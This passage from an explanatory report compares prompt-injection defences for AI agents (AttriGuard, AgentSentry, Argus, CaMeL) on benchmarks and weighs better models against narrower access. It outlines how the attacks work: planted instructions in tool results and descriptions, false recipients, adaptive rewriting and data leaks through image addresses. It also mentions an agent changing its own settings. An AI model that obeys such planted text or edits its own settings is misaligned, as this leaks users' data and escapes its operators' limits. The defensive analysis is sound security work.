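Two other defences let the agent read everything, then test whether the user's request or the untrusted text led to its next action. AttriGuard, which He and colleagues built, runs each step twice, the second time with the tool results rewritten so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. AttriGuard allows a tool call if the agent proposes a similar one both times, and blocks it if it appears only with the original text.

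On AgentDojo, no fixed attack succeeded. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 60% to 54% on Llama 3.3 70B, and tasks took about three times as long. When the attacking program could revise its text 200 times, using a description of the defence, it succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. Those were the lowest rates among the defences attacked this way, which did not include CaMeL.

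*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AttriGuard on other models and got less favourable results. Between 1.5% and 7.3% of fixed attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard intervened wrongly in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. Some of the difference could be because He and colleagues had excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attacks as outside AttriGuard's scope, though Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence.

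AgentSentry runs a similar test after each tool result. If the planned action depends on instructions in the result, AgentSentry removes them and lets the agent continue. None of 949 attacks succeeded on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-Max. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell by two percentage points on GPT-4o and five on Qwen3-Max, but rose by three on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Qwen3-Max, a harmless task took 38 seconds with AgentSentry and 17 without it.

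AgentSentry did worse when the planted text took effect many steps later, and 11 of 96 such attacks succeeded. In a separate test with attacks designed to defeat it, two of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent still succeeded. Both presented a false recipient as a fact, so there was no instruction to remove.

Neither AttriGuard nor AgentSentry would have covered the WhatsApp demonstration. AttriGuard rewrites tool results but not tool descriptions, and AgentSentry excludes malicious descriptions from its scope. AttriGuard also checks only tool calls, so it would have missed the image address in the agent's answer in the EchoLeak case. It excludes tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document asks. The BioShocking puzzle is close to such a task, because the user had asked the agent to play by the page's rules.

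### Checking actions in the operating system

Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a defence that works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or contact a server, so Argus doesn't depend on which model or tools the agent uses.

Argus records the user's request and works out which files and servers the request covers. If the user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the agent may change files in the project folder and download packages from an approved site. Argus also tracks any process that has read a sensitive file, such as one holding cloud credentials. If that process tries to contact a server that the user's request didn't name, Argus pauses the process. A small language model decides cases that simple rules can't settle. Argus stops only the offending process, so the agent can carry on with the task.

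The researchers tested Argus on ORBIT, their own benchmark, which has 126 attacks that use real commands. They ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
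| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus lowered agents' task completion rate by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The figures without Argus can't all come from 126 attacks, since no whole number out of 126 rounds to 97.3%. They fit a total of 111, so the researchers may have left out one group of 15, and the comparison may not be exact.

Argus did best against attacks that stole credentials or injected commands, stopping at least 73% of them on every model. It did much worse against attacks that used ordinary web requests, searches or file reads, which look the same in the kernel as legitimate work. It would probably have held Codex's change to its own settings, because the settings file was outside the Downloads folder. It could not have recognised the blind copy in postmark-mcp, because the copy travelled inside an encrypted request to Postmark.

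The researchers also compared Argus with CaMeL on GPT-5.1. Argus stopped 61% of the attacks and completed 98% of tasks, while CaMeL stopped 55% and completed 77%. CaMeL's result is far below its perfect score on AgentDojo. One reason may be that ORBIT includes 15 attacks in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but these could account for at most 15 of the 57 attacks CaMeL missed.

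### The patch for Copilot Studio

Vendors usually respond to a reported attack with a patch. Kale noted that Microsoft's patch for CVE-2026-21520, a flaw in Copilot Studio, closed only one path for leaks. The cause remained because an agent built with Copilot Studio still reads strangers' text together with its instructions and still has whatever access its builder gave it.

Anthropic's three rounds of fixes to Claude Code's GitHub Action followed the same pattern. Customers should still install such patches, since attackers can use the published method on anyone who hasn't. A company whose agent reads public forms and can email anyone should also ask whether the agent needs both abilities, because removing one would also protect the company from the next flaw of this kind.

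### Better models or less access

Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI expect training, classifiers and monitoring to reduce the risk to a level that customers can accept, much as banks accept some card fraud. They have good evidence from recent models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without any added defence, only 1.5% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded, and none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 did. A company using GPT-5.5 could reasonably object to a defence that reduced its completed tasks by a tenth, when all the attacks in those tests had failed without it.

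The UK's National Cyber Security Centre instead advises organisations to design their systems on the assumption that an agent can be fooled. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, gives similar advice in its 2026 list of risks for language model applications. Rahman and Kim quote its aim that "when the model is fooled—and it will be—nothing important breaks".

The results for GPT-5.5 also support this second position. The attacks that never worked on it used fixed text, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that result as general resistance. When Perplexity's researchers let attackers adapt their text, GPT-5.5 followed the injected instructions in most of the browsing tasks. The tasks were different, which explains some of the difference in results, but a company can't assume that attackers will use only old wording.

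Limits on access also protect against more kinds of failure. Nobody has reported any planted text for a model to resist at PocketOS or Binance, but a narrower token would probably have prevented most of the damage in both cases. The evidence therefore favours limiting access first wherever a leak would be serious, and using the best available model within those limits. The two also work well together, as the Argus results show. Claude Opus 4.7 already refused most attacks, which left Argus the fewest to stop, and it was the only model on which no attack succeeded with Argus in place.

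Some useful agents can't be limited in this way. A sales assistant may need to read a private mailbox, open messages from strangers and reply to people it has never written to before. A list of approved recipients wouldn't work, and asking someone to approve every reply would defeat the purpose. A broker could protect the mailbox password, but the company would be relying mostly on the model to protect the mailbox's contents. The company could have the assistant write drafts for a person to send, or give it a separate mailbox that contains only sales enquiries. If neither is practical, the company has to decide whether the time saved is worth the risk that the assistant will reply to a stranger with someone else's message.
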